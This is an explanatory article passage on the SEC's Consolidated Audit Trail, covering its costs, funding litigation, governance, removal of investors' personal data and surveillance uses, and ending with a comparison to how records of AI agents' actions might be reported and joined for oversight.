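The running cost per record was less than half what the SEC had expected. The SEC's estimates work out at about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the number of records in 2024 comes to about $1.60 per million. But the operators had more than ten times as many records as expected. Much of the growth came from options, where the typical number of price quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

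These amounts cover only the central system. Firms also pay to prepare their own reports, and one commenter on the 2010 proposal expected to spend $1.25 million to get started.

### Who pays and who decides

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. Brokers can advise the committee but cannot vote. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes counted in the SEC's April 2026 review.

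A 2023 funding order split the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA. But the exchanges could pass their third on to brokers, who could pass the whole bill on to investors. The organisations that set the budget might therefore pay none of it, which gave them little reason to economise.

The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the order. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down. As Brasher explains, the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the full cost when the original plan required both sides to contribute. The SEC had also refused to redo its 2016 economic analysis, even though it knew the real costs by then. The court didn't decide whether the CAT itself is lawful.

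The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026), an order of 16 March, approved a replacement funding model. The model lasts two years and keeps the three-way split, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities Association has challenged this order too. A brief published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) argues that the model raises questions under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which gives Congress control over federal spending.

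### One target for attackers

The original plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers. A thief who got into the database could have taken the details of investors at every broker.

Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin and a coalition of 23 state attorneys general doubted that the SEC could protect the CAT's data. In the American Securities Association's *Attorney General Griffin Leads 23 State Coalition Opposing SEC Investor Database*, Griffin points out that someone had hacked the SEC's own X account. Others objected to collecting the data even if it was secure. *Victory for liberty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the CAT "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector".

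The SEC removed the personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans. The reason, given in the SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025), was that criminals might use these details after a breach to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026 the SEC made the changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the operators delete the details they already held.

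The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers. If they need a name, they ask the broker, much as Shanghai's electric-car centre asks manufacturers for owners' names. Having to ask slows investigations and keeps the old blue sheets in use. The data could still be misused, because the code links a person's trades, as AOL's user numbers linked each user's searches, and a rival could profit from a fund's trading history without knowing the fund's name.

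The SEC's acting chairman said in 2025 that names, addresses and years of birth were "not necessary to achieve CAT's objectives". If so, the SEC could have avoided years of dispute by using the codes instead of these details from the start.

### What regulators get for the money

The CAT is the only source that lets US regulators follow an order across the whole market. This matters for "spoofing", in which a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. Blue sheets contain no cancelled orders, so they can't show it. The SEC has also cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. (Front-running means trading ahead of somebody else's large order to profit from the price change.)

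One prosecution isn't enough to show how many cases depended on the CAT. Most of the praise also comes from the organisations that use or run it. FINRA (2026) says it plays an essential role in overseeing the markets. The exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*), though this is partly because FINRA has shut down the old system. The brokers' position is better evidence, since they pay much of the bill. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* criticises the system's privacy risks, overspending and management, but asks the SEC to take it over rather than close it.

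The database might still give an incomplete account of another flash crash. In 2010, buyers disappeared first from the market for share-index futures and then from the market for the shares themselves. The CAT covers shares and options but not those futures, which a different agency oversees, so investigators would again have to combine two sets of records.

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the CAT. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan to which SEC chairman Paul Atkins contributed, had called for its abolition. But National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC decided the system was still necessary and blamed its problems on having 29 owners. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613, take direct control of the system and fund it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same data. The public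 can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* said in August that such changes were unlikely before late 2027.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An agent's task can pass through several companies, as a share order does. If Ana's agent attached a routing code to its hotel booking, the deployer and the booking site could each report the code, and a central database could join their records. Neither company would need to see the rest of the trip. Reports from both sides would also help expose missing records. If the booking site reported an agent's request and the deployer didn't, the overseer would know to ask why. This wouldn't work for an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because OpenAI holds the only company record of it.

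When several traders at a firm share an account, the CAT records the firm as the customer rather than the individual traders. Logs of AI systems have the same problem when agents share an access key, because the logs don't show which agent acted.

The number of AI records need not be an obstacle, since the CAT takes in about 200 times as many records a day as ChatGPT's 3 billion daily messages in 2025. As with China's electric cars, having data in fixed numerical fields matters more than the number of records. Financial firms had a widely used message format, called FIX, before the SEC proposed the CAT, and firms that used other formats could convert their data. The project still took 12 years, and chatbot conversations can't be converted in this way.

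Market rules are also clearer. The law already says what kinds of trading are illegal, and software can search for a trader who repeatedly places large orders and cancels them seconds later. Investigators may still need testimony to prove what the trader intended. An AI overseer would first have to decide which conversations count as harmful.

Removing personal details from chatbot conversations would also be harder. The SEC could delete customers' names and still monitor trading because the names were in separate fields from the trades. When somebody tells a chatbot about an illness or a plan to commit fraud, the personal details are part of the text that the overseer would need to read.
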